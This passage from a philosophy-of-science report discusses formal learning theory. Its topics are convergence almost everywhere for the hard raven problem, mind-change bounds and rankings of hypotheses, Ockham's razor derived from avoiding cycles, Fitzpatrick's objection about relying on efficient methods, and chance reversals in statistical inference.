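In what Lin calls the hard raven problem, the question is whether all ravens are black, including those the ornithologist would never see. A white raven that stays hidden for ever therefore counts against "all ravens are black", which it did not in the discussion so far. Her only background assumption is that ravens don't change colour. Each observation is a black raven, a non-black raven or something that isn't a raven.

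If a non-black raven can stay hidden forever, no method can converge to the truth in every world. Any data stream without a non-black raven is compatible with a world in which all ravens are black and with one in which a white raven is never observed. The observations are identical, so a method that converges to the truth in one world fails in the other. Schulte's repair doesn't help, because it requires the data stream to determine the true answer.

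Lin responds by looking for methods that converge *almost everywhere*. A set of worlds in which a given answer is true is *negligible* if every finite run of observations compatible with that answer can be extended to a longer finite run, also compatible with it, that rules out the whole set. For example, among the worlds where not all ravens are black, those where no nonblack raven is ever observed form a negligible set, because after any run of observations a white raven could appear next and rule them all out. A method converges almost everywhere if, for each answer, it fails in at most a negligible set of the worlds where that answer is true.

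He adds two ideals. A method converges on a *maximal domain* if no other method succeeds in all the same worlds and some more. It is *perfectly monotonic* if it withholds judgement until it can return a true verdict that it will never change. Combining three standards for where a method converges with three for how it converges gives nine modes, four of which are attainable here.

| Where the method converges | No further demand | Stable | Perfectly monotonic |
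|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Almost everywhere, on a maximal domain | Attainable | Attainable | Impossible |
| Almost everywhere | Attainable | Attainable | Impossible |

The bold method converges almost everywhere, since it fails only where exceptions exist but are never observed. A perverse variant also converges almost everywhere. It answers no as long as it has seen only black ravens, and otherwise copies the bold method. If the stream contains only black ravens, the variant is wrong when all ravens are black and right when an unobserved one is white. This adds only one failure, which is negligible, so requiring convergence almost everywhere doesn't exclude the variant.

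Requiring stability rules out the perverse method. Suppose the ornithologist sees a black raven, then a crow, then a white raven. The perverse method returns no, then yes, then no, so it drops the correct answer, which was no throughout. Stability still allows a method that matches the bold one except that it never gives an answer on the stream containing only black ravens. Requiring a maximal domain excludes this method, because the bold method succeeds in every world where it does and in one more.

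Lin proves that every method with the strongest attainable combination never returns no before a non-black raven appears and, if none ever appears, eventually returns yes and never changes that answer. He takes this to justify inferring that all ravens, including hidden ones, are black. The first feature again restricts what the ornithologist may print on 1 June, but the second sets no deadline for returning yes.

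How much this justifies depends on how much convergence "almost everywhere" matters. The term has nothing to do with how probable the neglected worlds are. Lin warns against ignoring a possibility because it is negligible in this sense, since every single possible world is negligible in the same sense. Suppose the ornithologist thinks that, if she never meets a non-black raven, the odds are nine to one that none exist rather than that some stay hidden. Both possibilities predict the same observations, so no number of black ravens will shift those odds. Her probability that all ravens are black can approach 90%, but no higher. Lin's Bayesian version of the standard requires it to approach 100%, so she must give hidden ravens zero probability from the start. That is a lot to require for a better mode of convergence if she has heard rumours of a white species that avoids people.

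The strategy also requires a highest attainable standard. Lin (2024), in *Scientific Realism vs. Anti-Realism*, acknowledges that some standards may be impossible to rank against each other and that there may be no unique highest one. His 2022 account does not cover questions on which even convergence almost everywhere is unattainable. One such question is whether only finitely many swans are black, without the assumption that one colour eventually stops appearing. Any finite run of observations can continue in a way that makes a given method fail, so the failures are never confined to a negligible set.

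### Better in the limit, worse on the day

A method that fails the minimum requirement can still be right sooner than one that meets it, as the fixed estimate of one half was when Reichenbach's rule was slow. If 1,000 black swans are followed by only white ones, someone who always answers "nearly all white" is right from the first bird, while the 70% rule is wrong until swan 3,334. If the guide goes to press after 3,000 swans, it will contain a falsehood if it relies on the 70% rule, which converges, but not if it relies on the fixed answer.

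Convergence doesn't settle the choice between two reliable methods either. A simple majority rule that switches when the other colour pulls ahead would reach the correct verdict here at swan 2,001, which is 1,333 birds sooner than the 70% rule. But if 1,000 black swans come first, then 1,500 white ones, and then only black ones, the white share never exceeds 60%, so the 70% rule keeps its correct initial verdict throughout. The majority rule switches to the wrong verdict at swan 2,001 and returns to the correct one only at swan 3,001.

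Schulte proves that such trade-offs are general. If a reliable method always returns a verdict that it would keep for good on some possible continuation of the data, another method can reach the truth sooner in some world only by disagreeing with one of these verdicts. The other method is then wrong in the world where the first has already settled on that verdict, so it reaches the truth later there.

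By this test of speed, even the doctored raven method is as good as the bold one. If a white raven turns up among the first million birds, the doctored method's no is correct from the start, while the bold method becomes correct only later. Which of them is right after 400 black ravens depends on whether a white one is still to come. The ornithologist may have a view on how likely that is, but the theory gives probability no role in the problem. Suppes (1998), in *Review of Kevin Kelly, The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, took the book's thesis to be that computability should replace probability as the central concept in accounts of inductive inquiry, and called it "extravagant". To have a reason for preferring yes to no on 1 June without using probabilities, the ornithologist has to care about something besides where and how soon a method converges, such as how often it makes her change her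 mind before it does.

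## The reply from bounds on mind changes

Every time the ornithologist changes her verdict, the publisher has to print a corrected edition. If she knows only that her method succeeds in the limit, she knows that the corrections will end but not how many there will be. A method with a known bound on that number would be more useful to her. Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, credits Putnam's 1965 paper with the idea of counting changes of verdict. He uses it as a middle way between requiring a method to point to the true theory immediately and requiring only that it converge. The first standard is too strong because no method can meet it without assuming in advance what kind of theory is true, and the second is too weak because a method can converge despite almost any initial bias.

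A *mind change* occurs when a method replaces one verdict with an incompatible one. A method's *mind-change bound* is the largest number of mind changes it can make in any allowed world. A first verdict doesn't count as a mind change, so a method that returns no verdict for 400 ravens and then returns yes has made no mind changes.

Counting mind changes also requires a rule for silence after a first verdict. Without one, a method could go from "yes" to silence to "no" without adding to the count. In the section "Mind Change Complexity" of *Systems That Learn* (1999), Sanjay Jain and colleagues don't allow a learner to fall silent again once it has given a hypothesis. In *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry*, Schulte (2001) allows it but counts the withdrawal as a mind change.

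Someone who never answers never changes her mind, so the number of mind changes is only useful for comparing methods that succeed in the limit. Even among these, no method has the fewest changes in every world, because any method could save a change in some world by waiting for one more raven before it returns yes. But a method that always waits never returns yes, so it fails if all ravens are black. Schulte therefore compares worst cases. Among the methods that succeed in the limit, he prefers those with the smallest mind-change bound.

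### One change or two

The bold raven method changes its mind at most once, when the first non-black raven appears. No method that succeeds in the limit has a smaller bound, because any such method must return yes after some run of black ravens, and the next raven may be white.

Suppose a contrary method returns no after 400 black ravens. If the black ravens continue, it must eventually switch to yes. The next raven may then be white, and the method has to switch back to no, so the publisher needs two corrected editions instead of one. Postponing the switch to yes doesn't help, because a white raven can follow it at any point. This is a *forcing argument*, which shows that for any method of a given kind, some possible run of observations forces it to make a certain number of changes.

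A method that succeeds in the limit with at most one mind change therefore never returns "no" while every raven so far has been black. It may still withhold a verdict, but if it returned "yes" instead, it would reach the truth sooner in the all-black world and no later in any other. If we require the smallest bound on mind changes and also require that no other reliable method be faster in this sense, only the bold method is left. It returns "yes" on 1 June, whereas convergence alone allowed any verdict on that date. The two extra requirements therefore answer the arbitrary-beginning complaint for this question.

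Schulte proves the result for a physicist who wants to know whether a certain particle exists and assumes that, if it does, some experiment will eventually detect it. The physicist may have to change her mind once if she denies that the particle exists until an experiment detects it, and twice if she starts by believing in it. The result doesn't settle whether she should be confident that the particle doesn't exist.

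### Green and grue emeralds

The same argument works for Goodman's emeralds, which are either all green or, for some time t, all grue(t), meaning green if examined before t and blue otherwise. Someone following the natural rule projects "all green" until a blue emerald appears, and so changes their mind at most once.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it with a rule that projects grue(3) after one green emerald, predicting that the second emerald will be green and all later ones blue. If the second and third emeralds are both green, grue(3) is false. If green emeralds keep coming, the rule must eventually switch to projecting "all green", or it would fail in the case where all emeralds are green. The next emerald may then be blue, which forces a second change. The argument applies to any rule that projects a grue hypothesis after only green emeralds, however distant the critical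 time t is.

For the ravens, stability ruled out returning "no" too early, but it is less useful here. Consider a rule that goes from grue(3) to "all green" and then to the correct grue hypothesis. It abandons only false verdicts, so it counts as stable, but the mind-change bound excludes it.

The preference for "all green" comes from an asymmetry between the hypotheses. No finite data can prove that all emeralds are green, but finite data can prove any particular grue hypothesis, since t−1 green emeralds followed by a blue one rule out every hypothesis except grue(t).

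Suppose instead that the last possible critical time is 100. Then the data settle the question by the hundredth emerald at the latest, and a rule that waits until then needs no mind changes. If we also want a rule that no other reliable rule beats for speed, Schulte shows that two rules tie with at most one mind change each. One starts by projecting "all green" and the other by projecting grue(100). So the argument singles out "all green" when there is no last critical time, and in that case the inquirer also has no date by which the data must settle the question.

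### Ranking hypotheses by elimination

Instead of finding a new forcing argument for each question, we can calculate the smallest possible bound. The Stanford encyclopedia gives this procedure:

- At stage 0, remove every hypothesis that finite data would prove if it were true.
- At stage 1, treat the removed hypotheses as ruled out, and remove every hypothesis that finite data would now prove if it were true.
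- Continue in this way until no hypothesis is left or none of those left meets the test.

The *rank* of a hypothesis is the number of the stage that removes it.

Suppose an engineer wants to know how many kinds of fault a device has, and knows that it has at most three. Each test either shows one new kind or is clean, and every kind the device has will eventually show up. If tests show three kinds, the answer must be three. If we exclude three as a possible answer, two observed kinds prove that the answer is two, and so on down to none.

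| Question | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Mind changes in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are all ravens black? | No | Yes | | | 1 |
| Which colour rule do the emeralds follow? | Every grue(t) | All green | | | 1 |
| How many kinds of fault does the device have? | Three | Two | One | None | 3 |

For questions like these, a method can succeed in the limit with at most n mind changes exactly when the procedure removes the last hypothesis by stage n, counting from zero.

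The encyclopedia entry counts hypotheses with a higher rank as simpler, so "all ravens are black" is simpler than "some raven is not black". A later passage gives the simpler hypothesis the lower rank, which conflicts with the procedure's result for the ravens. In this report, a hypothesis removed later has a higher rank and is simpler.

At most n changes are needed by a method that returns the highest-ranked hypothesis that fits the data and, if several tie for highest, keeps its previous verdict or gives none. Each mind change takes it to a lower rank, and there are only n ranks below the highest. All n changes may be necessary. Suppose the method has settled on a hypothesis of rank n. Stage n−1 didn't remove this hypothesis, so the same data must also fit some other hypothesis of rank n−1. If that one is true, the method has to move to it, and the argument then repeats down to rank 0.

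The hypotheses also have to be specific enough. Suppose the engineer asks only whether the device has exactly one kind of fault. The answer "no" covers devices with no faults and those with two or three kinds. Under the encyclopedia's wording, we can remove a hypothesis at stage 0 if some finite data would prove it. Observing two kinds of fault would prove "no", so the procedure would end at stage 1. But the engineer may have to change answers twice, from "no" to "yes" after seeing one kind of fault and back to "no" after seeing a second. Schulte also gives two as the number for questions of this form. We get the right number by ranking possible worlds instead of hypotheses. Worlds with two or three kinds of fault go at stage 0, because finite data there settle the question. Worlds with one kind go at stage 1, and those with none go at stage 2.

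In *Mind Change Efficient Learning* (2005), Luo and Schulte prove a corresponding theorem for language learning. Their ranking comes from Georg Cantor, who in 1883 studied what is left of a set of points after repeatedly removing the isolated ones. Here, a language is isolated if finite data single it out.

Keeping to the smallest bound on mind changes can also require a method to wait. Suppose a learner has to identify a pattern from strings of digits, and the first string is 10. The strings might all begin with 1, they might all end with 0, or there might be no restriction. A learner that guesses "begins with 1" has to switch to "ends with 0" if the next string is 00, and then has to drop the restriction if the third is 11. A learner that makes no guess until the second string, then guesses "ends with 0", changes its mind only once on the same strings. The two restricted patterns have the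 same rank, so neither is the uniquely simplest, and guessing between them can waste a change. The drawback of waiting is that the learner has no answer after the first string, even if "begins with 1" is correct.

A small overall bound doesn't fully control early verdicts either. Suppose the engineer's method gives no verdict for the first 100 tests unless a fault appears, and returns "three" if one does. If no more faults appear, it must eventually change to "one". Later faults can then force it to "two" and back to "three". These three changes match the best possible bound for the whole question, although two would have been enough after the first fault. The method can start with a foolish verdict and still meet the bound because it saved a change by giving no verdict before the first fault.

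Luo and Schulte exclude such methods by requiring the best possible bound on future mind changes, both at the start and after any data the learner may have seen. With a finite bound, a method that meets this standard can return a hypothesis that fits the data only if that hypothesis alone has the highest rank. According to the Stanford encyclopedia, aiming for stable belief in addition to convergence turns a theory with no short-run advice into one with a complete prescription. This slightly overstates the result, since the method may also return nothing. The theory determines which verdict the engineer should give if she gives one, but only a separate demand for speed requires her to give it.

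### Three faults and no date

Suppose the engineer's method reports the number of kinds of fault seen so far. Its verdict starts at "none" and changes at most three times, because the device can't have more than three kinds of fault. When she finds the third kind, she knows the verdict is final.

Suppose instead that she has found one kind of fault and then run 10,000 clean tests. The method returns "one", and up to two changes remain, the same number as immediately after the first fault. Another million clean tests would not reduce it. However many clean tests she waits for after the first fault, there is an allowed world in which a second kind of fault appears on the next test. Until then, her observations are the same as they would be if the device had only one kind of fault, so she cannot tell which world she is in.

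The bound limits how many reversals remain, but it shows that the method has settled only once all the allowed reversals have happened. For this device, that happens only if the device is as bad as her assumptions allow. If it has at most two kinds of fault, the method eventually settles on the truth, but she never finds out that it has. Likewise, the ornithologist finds out only if there is a white raven.

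The bound still has some practical value. If every change of verdict means reprinting the device's manual, the manufacturer can set aside money for three reprints and know that it will be enough. But the bound doesn't limit the harm a false verdict causes before the next reprint. Someone who relies on the verdict "one" while the device has an undiscovered second fault may do so for a day or thirty years, and either way discovering the fault adds only one mind change.

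To work out when she can stop, the engineer needs an assumption about how long faults take to appear. Suppose she knows that while any kind of fault remains undiscovered, a new kind will appear within 1,000 tests of the last discovery, or of the start if she has found none. Then 1,000 clean tests in a row show that no kinds are left to find. She needs at most 3,000 tests in total, because by then she will have either found all three possible kinds or had 1,000 clean tests in a row. In general, if the longest gap is G tests and there are at most n kinds of fault, she needs at most nG tests. If she had found one fault and then run 10,000 clean tests, she would have known 9,000 tests ago that her answer was final.

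Once the engineer knows the gap, she can stay silent until the question is settled and then answer without any mind changes, so she no longer needs the bound to limit her corrections. Schulte proves that a method can guarantee the truth by a fixed date only if the data must settle the question by some fixed date in every allowed world. The number of possible reversals doesn't give such a date by itself.

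The engineer can't infer the longest gap from a run of clean tests, because a longer gap would look the same until the next fault appeared. She might infer it from the design of the device, if she knows that every 1,000 tests exercise each component in every way that could reveal a fault. An assumption about the probability of a fault in each test would give her only a stopping rule with a stated chance of error.

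### When the count starts late

Sometimes no finite bound on mind changes is available at the start, but one becomes available after the first change. Schulte describes an example called Hypergrue, which he credits to Kevin Kelly. Emeralds may change colour repeatedly, but if the first change comes at emerald t, at most t more can follow. A natural rule projects "all green" until a blue emerald appears, and then projects the current colour until it changes again. If the first blue emerald is number 40, at most 40 more mind changes remain. But the first blue emerald may come arbitrarily late, so no finite bound can be given in advance.

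For questions of this kind, *On the Role of Procrastination for Machine Learning* (Freivalds and Smith, 1992) introduced bounds that use *ordinals*, which continue the sequence of counting numbers beyond the finite ones. The first infinite ordinal is ω. The learner has a counter that must go down at every mind change. If the counter is at ω, the next mind change must lower it to a finite number, which can be as large as we like, and each later change must lower it further.

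Luo and Schulte illustrate this with a problem that amounts to finding the smallest number on an endless list of non-negative whole numbers. Before the first number appears, the bound is ω. If that number is 5, at most five changes remain, because the smallest number seen can fall no further than 0.

Larger ordinals allow the learner to set a new limit after using up the old one. With a counter at ω + ω, for example, it can name a finite number at the first change, make that many further changes, and then name another finite number at the change after those. In *Ordinal mind change complexity of language identification*, Ambainis, Jain and Sharma (1999) describe ordinal bounds as measuring how far a learner has to keep revising its estimate of the remaining changes.

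An ordinal bound guarantees that the changes will end, because no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever. But it is less useful to someone planning for corrections. With a bound of ω, a publisher can't know how many reprints to budget for until after the first one, and the number may then be too large to help.

Some questions, such as the one about the swans, don't have even an ordinal bound. The ornithologist could see white swans until her method returns "nearly all white", then black swans until it returns "nearly all black", and so on. Her background assumptions allow every finite part of this sequence, because one of the colours could always stop appearing afterwards. An ordinal counter that went down at each change would have to go down forever, which is impossible. The elimination procedure gives the same result, because it removes nothing at stage 0 if finite data never prove either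 answer, and so it goes no further.

### Conservation laws

Schulte applies mind-change bounds to a real problem in particle physics. Physicists observe reactions in which some particles turn into others, and look for conservation laws that explain why other reactions never occur. A conservation law assigns each kind of particle a number, such as its electric charge, and requires the total to be the same before and after every reaction.

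His method returns a set of laws that permits all the reactions observed so far and rules out as many others as possible. The laws can't rule out every unobserved reaction, because permitting some reactions means permitting others too. If particle A can turn into B, and B into C, then A, B and C must have the same value under every conservation law, so no such law can forbid A from turning into C.

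The Stanford encyclopedia reports that with n known particles, this method changes its mind at most n times, and that it is the only method that minimises mind changes for this problem. Luo and Schulte explain the bound with linear algebra. We can write each reaction as a list of n numbers that records how many particles of each kind it adds or removes. The method treats a reaction as possible if it is a combination of the observed ones, so it changes its verdict only when physicists observe a reaction that is not such a combination. This can happen at most n times, because at most n lists of n numbers can be linearly independent.

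The encyclopedia gives n as around 200, which is a weak limit at the start of the inquiry. But the maximum number of changes left falls with each independent reaction, and it equals the number of independent laws that the method still returns. On the evidence the encyclopedia describes, the method's laws make the same predictions as the conservation of charge, baryon number, muon number, tau number and lepton number in the standard theory of particle physics. If none of these five follows from the others, at most five changes remain.

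The method agrees with the physicists, which suggests that minimising mind changes reasonably describes how they generalise from reactions. This agreement is weaker evidence that the laws are true, because the method and the physicists rely on the same observations. The bound also assumes that the list of particles is complete. If physicists add a new particle, n goes up by one, and there may be one more change. Schulte later extended the method to propose unseen particles, and on the known data it rediscovered the electron antineutrino. Even with a complete list, a physicist who knew that at most five changes remained would not know when the next one would come, or whether it would come at all.

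## Whether an efficient method's current verdict deserves confidence

A small enough bound on mind changes determines which answer the ornithologist should give on 1 June, if she gives one, but not whether she should believe it. Kevin Kelly thinks she should, because believing the verdicts of an efficient method is the most direct way to reach true beliefs. Simon Fitzpatrick, a philosopher at John Carroll University, objects that this gives nobody a reason to rely on such a verdict in practice, for example when deciding whether to board an aircraft.

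### The straightest possible path

Genin and Kelly (2015), in *Theory Choice, Theory Change, and Inductive Truth-Conduciveness*, think it is too much to require that a theory's simplicity indicate its truth. Kelly had earlier compared a fixed preference for simple theories to a broken thermometer, whose reading can't depend on the temperature. But he also thought that convergence alone is too weak a requirement. The fact that later data will correct a bias towards simplicity doesn't by itself justify the bias, just as being able to fix a flat tyre doesn't mean that the flat helps us get to work.

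Kelly, Konstantin Genin and Hanti Lin look for a standard between these two in *Realism, rhetoric, and reliability* (2016), and credit Carnap's 1945 paper with the suggestion. Their standard is the straightest possible convergence to the truth, which means avoiding needless mind changes and needless *cycles*. A method completes a cycle when it replaces a verdict with an incompatible one and later returns to the first, even if it is silent in between, as when it goes from no to silence to yes and later back to no.

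Cycles matter because they involve dropping a true verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a change from a true verdict to a false one *regressive*. A method that succeeds in the limit must eventually return to any true verdict it has dropped, so every regressive change leads to a cycle. Conversely, if a method completes a cycle and its latest verdict fits the data, that verdict may be true, in which case the method started the cycle with a true verdict and dropped it.

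If the ornithologist's method never makes a regressive change, and "all ravens are black" is true when she prints it, no later edition will replace it with a falsehood. But she can't tell from this guarantee whether the statement is true.

Like Lin's requirement of stability, a ban on cycles allows a method to begin badly. Someone examining emeralds can project one grue hypothesis after another before settling on "all green" without violating the ban, because each hypothesis they drop is false.

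### Why avoiding cycles favours simple hypotheses

Genin and Kelly count one hypothesis as simpler than a rival if any finite data that fit the first also fit the second. Suppose a physicist wants to know whether two quantities are related by a straight line or a parabola, and her measurements are never exact. Any finite set of measurements that fits a line also fits a parabola with a slight enough bend, so the line is simpler. The reverse doesn't hold, because precise enough measurements of a parabola will eventually rule out every line.

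Kelly and Genin's *Simplicity and Scientific Questions* states the theorem that every method that succeeds in the limit without cycles obeys Ockham's razor. Such a method never returns a hypothesis while the data still allow a simpler one, although it may return nothing.

To see why, suppose the physicist's method returns "parabola" while her data still fit a line. If the relation is a line, the method must eventually switch to "line". But the measurements up to that point also fit some slightly bent parabola. If that parabola is the truth, the method must eventually switch back to "parabola", completing a cycle in which it gave up a true verdict for a false one. The general proof has the same three steps.

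The argument shows only that someone who starts with the more complex hypothesis risks a detour she could have avoided. It doesn't assume that nature is simple or that lines are more probable than parabolas.

For some questions, no method can avoid cycles. Any finite tally of swans fits both "nearly all white" and "nearly all black", so each answer counts as simpler than the other, and any verdict breaks the rule. Kelly and Genin report a theorem by Alexandru Baltag, Nina Gierasimczuk and Sonja Smets that if a question can be settled in the limit, we can always divide its answers more finely so that some method settles the new question without cycles. For the swans, we can ask which colour is the exception and exactly how many exceptions there are. A method can then assume that the rarer colour so far is the exception and that no more exceptions will come. It never returns to an exact number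 it has given up, because the data have already refuted it. But someone who only wants to know the usual colour may see the answer go from white to black and back to white.

### Fitzpatrick's passengers

Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, accepts that simple theories offer an efficient route to the truth. He also takes seriously Kelly's argument that we should believe the theories we adopt along the way, because a scientist who never believes her current theory will never converge to a true belief, and one who waits before believing it will take longer to get there.

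His objection starts from Kelly's claim that we choose theories mainly for their simplicity. However well we test a theory, infinitely many rivals fit all the data so far but make different predictions. If we prefer the accepted theory because it is simpler, then the justification for preferring simplicity must also support our use of that theory in practice.

Wesley Salmon had raised a similar problem for Karl Popper in *Rational Prediction* (1981). Popper called a theory well corroborated if it had survived severe tests, but he meant this only as a report of its past performance. Salmon pointed out that people use theories' predictions to build bridges and prescribe medicines, often with lives at risk. Popper could explain why scientists prefer one unrefuted theory to another, but not why anyone should rely more on the preferred theory's predictions.

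Fitzpatrick argues that Kelly faces the same problem. Engineers judge an aircraft fit to fly by the accepted principles of aerodynamics. A rival theory could agree with every observation so far but predict that these aircraft will start falling out of the sky tomorrow. Kelly can say that adopting the rival risks an unnecessary change of theory. But passengers booked on tomorrow's flight want to know whether the aircraft will stay up, and they can't learn that from how efficiently scientists approach the truth. Fitzpatrick concludes that Kelly gives us no reason to expect the theory an efficient method selects to serve our immediate needs better than one picked at random from all those that fit the data.

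He makes an exception for cases where the data and background assumptions together rule out every theory but one, though he thinks scientists are rarely in that position. The remaining theory's predictions are then as trustworthy as the assumptions, but deduction from those assumptions, rather than simplicity, supports them.

The objection also doesn't require the passengers to be able to check that the method is reliable. Fitzpatrick contrasts Kelly's view with Alvin Goldman's, on which a way of forming beliefs is reliable if most of the beliefs it produces are true. A method reliable in Goldman's sense would support tomorrow's prediction even if nobody could prove its reliability. But Kelly's sense allows any finite number of false verdicts before the method settles.

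### Two replies on Kelly's behalf

One of the two replies Fitzpatrick considers is that nothing better is available. Nobody has answered Hume's doubts about induction, and attempts to show that simple theories are more probable assume what they need to prove.

Kelly's 2005 paper supports the second half of this reply. Suppose a simple theory can be true in one way and a complex theory in 100 ways. We give each theory a probability of 50% and divide the complex theory's share equally, so each version gets 0.5%. If the data then rule out everything except the simple theory and one version of the complex one, the simple theory is 100 times as probable as that version, just as it was before we had any data. Someone who had given all 101 possibilities the same probability would now consider the two equally likely.

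Fitzpatrick agrees that no fully adequate theory of inductive support exists. But he thinks an account of science that gives us no confidence in what our best theories predict hasn't solved the problem. He compares it to an answer to scepticism about the external world that gives us no grounds for believing we have hands. Salmon had said that Popper's attempt to remove confirmation from science would, if it succeeded, kill science.

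Genin and Kelly's later work is closest to this first reply. They grant that inductive inferences remain subject to an "arbitrarily high chance of error", but answer that we can make progress if we don't demand the impossible. They therefore accept Fitzpatrick's premise about tomorrow's prediction, but disagree with him about whether a justification of scientific method must provide what he asks for.

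The other reply is that efficiency might justify degrees of belief. If someone who updates her probabilities on evidence converges efficiently, perhaps that gives her reason to hold those probabilities, including her probability that the aircraft will stay up. Fitzpatrick answers that this justification would still concern only where the probabilities lead in the long run.

A version of the raven problem supports him. Two ornithologists answer yes whenever their probability that all ravens are black exceeds one half. One starts at 99.9%. The other starts at 51% and gives nearly all of the remaining 49% to raven 401 being the first white one. After 400 black ravens, both answer yes. Both will succeed in the limit, and neither will change her mind more than once. But the first thinks the next raven has at most a 0.1% chance of being white, while the second puts the chance at nearly 49%. Their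 methods are equally efficient, so we can't use efficiency to choose between these numbers.

Kelly's 2005 paper contains material for a third reply, though it also shows that finding the true theory and predicting well can require different methods. A complex theory has many adjustable numbers, and estimating them all from limited data introduces errors. Even if we knew that the complex theory was true, we might predict better with a false but simpler one. Kelly adds, however, that this kind of accuracy concerns new data from the same source. To predict the effects of changing something, such as prescribing a medicine (one of Salmon's own examples), we may need the true causal theory. Someone who has to act may therefore have a practical reason to seek the truth as well as good forecasts, but when she must act, she still doesn't know whether her method has found the truth.

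### When more data make the right verdict less likely

When Fitzpatrick wrote, nobody had extended the efficiency argument to statistics, where data rarely refute a hypothesis outright. Even a million heads in a row, for example, would not rule out that a coin is fair. Genin's *Research Statement* says that the philosopher Elliott Sober and others doubted that the argument could apply to statistics, and that Genin's dissertation resolves the problem.

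Genin and Kelly took a first step in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (2017), where a method solves a statistical question *in chance* if, in every allowed world, its chance of returning the true verdict approaches 100% as the sample grows. That chance may fall along the way, which the encyclopedia calls a *chance reversal*. In its example, a trial of a vaccine that works has a 90% chance of showing that it works with 1,000 patients. If the same method had only an 80% chance with 1,500 patients, the researchers would be less likely to find the truth after collecting more data. A second team could then fail to replicate a true result even though its trial was larger.

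This happens with ordinary tests. Suppose we call a coin biased towards heads only if a fair coin would produce at least that many heads with a probability of 5% or less. With five, six or seven flips, this requires every flip to be heads. With eight flips, seven heads are enough. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time therefore has the following chances of passing the test:

| Flips | Heads required | Chance that we correctly call the coin biased |
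|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 59% |
| 6 | 6 | 53% |
| 7 | 7 | 48% |
| 8 | 7 | 81% |

The chance falls because the required number of heads must be a whole number. Genin notes in *Dissertation Abstract* that the statisticians Michael Chernick and Christine Liu observed this pattern in standard tests, and argues that similar problems affect all methods of statistical inference. For this coin, we could avoid the drop by ignoring flips six and seven until we have the eighth.

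According to the encyclopedia, Genin (2018), in *The Topology of Statistical Inquiry*, shows that in many situations we can keep chance reversals below any threshold we choose. The encyclopedia's formula compares each sample size only with the next, so many small drops could add up to a large one. A researcher planning a larger trial needs the condition to hold for any two sample sizes, and Genin has also stated it that way. If her first trial had a 90% chance of finding the truth and the threshold is two percentage points, a larger trial has at least an 88% chance. But she can't tell from this whether the first trial's chance was 90% or 9%, because that depends on how well the vaccine works.

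The theory does include one guarantee that holds at every sample size. Genin and Kelly prove a statistical version of the theorem about cycles. If a method keeps its cycles as small as possible up to some tolerance, say 5%, then its chance of returning a hypothesis more complex than the truth is always below 5%. "The coin is fair" is simpler than "the coin is biased", because a slight enough bias is almost impossible to distinguish from fairness in any given sample. So if the coin is fair, the method has less than a 5% chance of calling it biased, whether we flip it 50 times or 50,000.

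We can't guarantee in advance that the verdict "fair" has a low chance of error. Suppose that after 1,000 flips a test has a 95% chance of calling a fair coin fair. Then it has more than a 90% chance of giving the same verdict on a coin that lands heads 50.1% of the time, because 1,000 flips of the two coins look almost the same. That verdict would be false, and with a smaller bias the chance of error would be even closer to 95%. More flips would reveal this bias, but there is always a smaller one that would probably go undetected. Genin and Kelly (2018), in *Inductive vs. Deductive Statistical Inference*, call an inference deductive only if we can guarantee in advance that its chance of error is as small as we like. Only the verdict "biased" can meet this standard.

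In some problems, a method can even be almost certain to return several false verdicts in succession. Kelly and Conor Mayo-Wilson prove this for certain causal questions in *Causal Conclusions that Flip Repeatedly and Their Justification* (2012). For any method that succeeds in the limit, they describe worlds where it very probably returns one theory at one sample size, another at a larger one, and so on. Limiting chance reversals doesn't prevent this, because the theories that the method drops along the way are false. A researcher in such a world who stops at the wrong moment is almost certain to get a false verdict, even with a method that is as efficient as possible.

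### An error rate that never rises

A similar problem arises when the goal is prediction. Suppose we see examples labelled 0 or 1 and have to predict the labels of new ones. A learning rule is *universally consistent* if, whatever process generates the examples, its average error approaches the lowest possible as the sample grows. Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi conjectured in 1996 that no such rule could also guarantee that its average error never rises. Pestov (2022) constructed such a rule in *A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error*.

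To see why the error can rise, suppose half of all ravens live in the north, where 10% are white, and half live in the south, where all are black. We observe three ravens at random and predict that every other raven has the majority colour. This prediction is wrong about 5.7% of the time. If we instead observe three ravens from each region and predict each region's colour separately, we are wrong about 12.2% of the time in the north and never in the south, or 6.1% overall. We predict worse with twice as much data because black is the best prediction in both regions, so separating them gains nothing, and a sample of three is more likely to have a white majority if all three ravens come from the north.

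A rule that never divides the sample can miss real differences between regions, so it isn't universally consistent. Pestov's rule divides a region only after a separate batch of data confirms that both labels are common enough there. Until it has enough data to do this safely, it repeats its previous predictions. Pestov says the rule is too slow for practical use, and finding a natural rule with the same property remains an open problem.

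Someone who uses such a rule knows that collecting more data won't make her predictions worse on average, but not how good they are now. Suppose we change the rule so that it uses only the first example until it has seen a million, and after that works as before. Its average error still never rises and approaches the lowest possible, but until the millionth example its predictions may be no better than a guess from one example. The guarantee is also an average over possible samples, so a new observation may still make her predictions worse.

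### Relying on a policy and relying on its verdict

The dispute between Kelly and Fitzpatrick therefore depends on whether a good reason to follow a policy is also a good reason to rely on what it returns today. It may be for a publisher who aims to print few corrected editions, because the publisher follows the policy by printing the efficient method's current verdict. The publisher doesn't need a separate reason to think this year's edition is correct.

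Kelly argues that we should believe the current theory because otherwise we won't end up with a true belief. But a scientist can accept this argument and still refuse to stake her life on the theory today. Some philosophers hold that a true belief counts as knowledge only if no further evidence would lead us to give it up for a falsehood. A method that never makes regressive changes can help meet this condition, so on this view the ornithologist might know that all ravens are black. But that requires her verdict to be true, and on 1 June she can't tell whether it is.

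Fitzpatrick goes slightly too far when he says that efficiency is completely unrelated to short-run accuracy. Suppose the laws of aerodynamics might change once, permanently, on some unknown day. An efficient method predicts that aircraft will fly until it observes the change, and then predicts that they won't, so it is wrong on at most one day. A method that always predicts that aircraft won't fly could be wrong for thousands of days. Somebody who had to rely on one of these methods every day, and could survive a mistake, would have a good reason to choose the efficient one.

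Even for a single flight, the limit on mistakes helps if the passenger picks her date at random from the next 10,000 days, because her chance of picking the one bad day is then at most 1 in 10,000. But that figure depends partly on the random choice. If she is booked on tomorrow's flight, she needs a reason to think tomorrow is no likelier than any other day to be the bad one, and the method's efficiency doesn't provide that reason.

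## The demand for a known sample size or stopping rule

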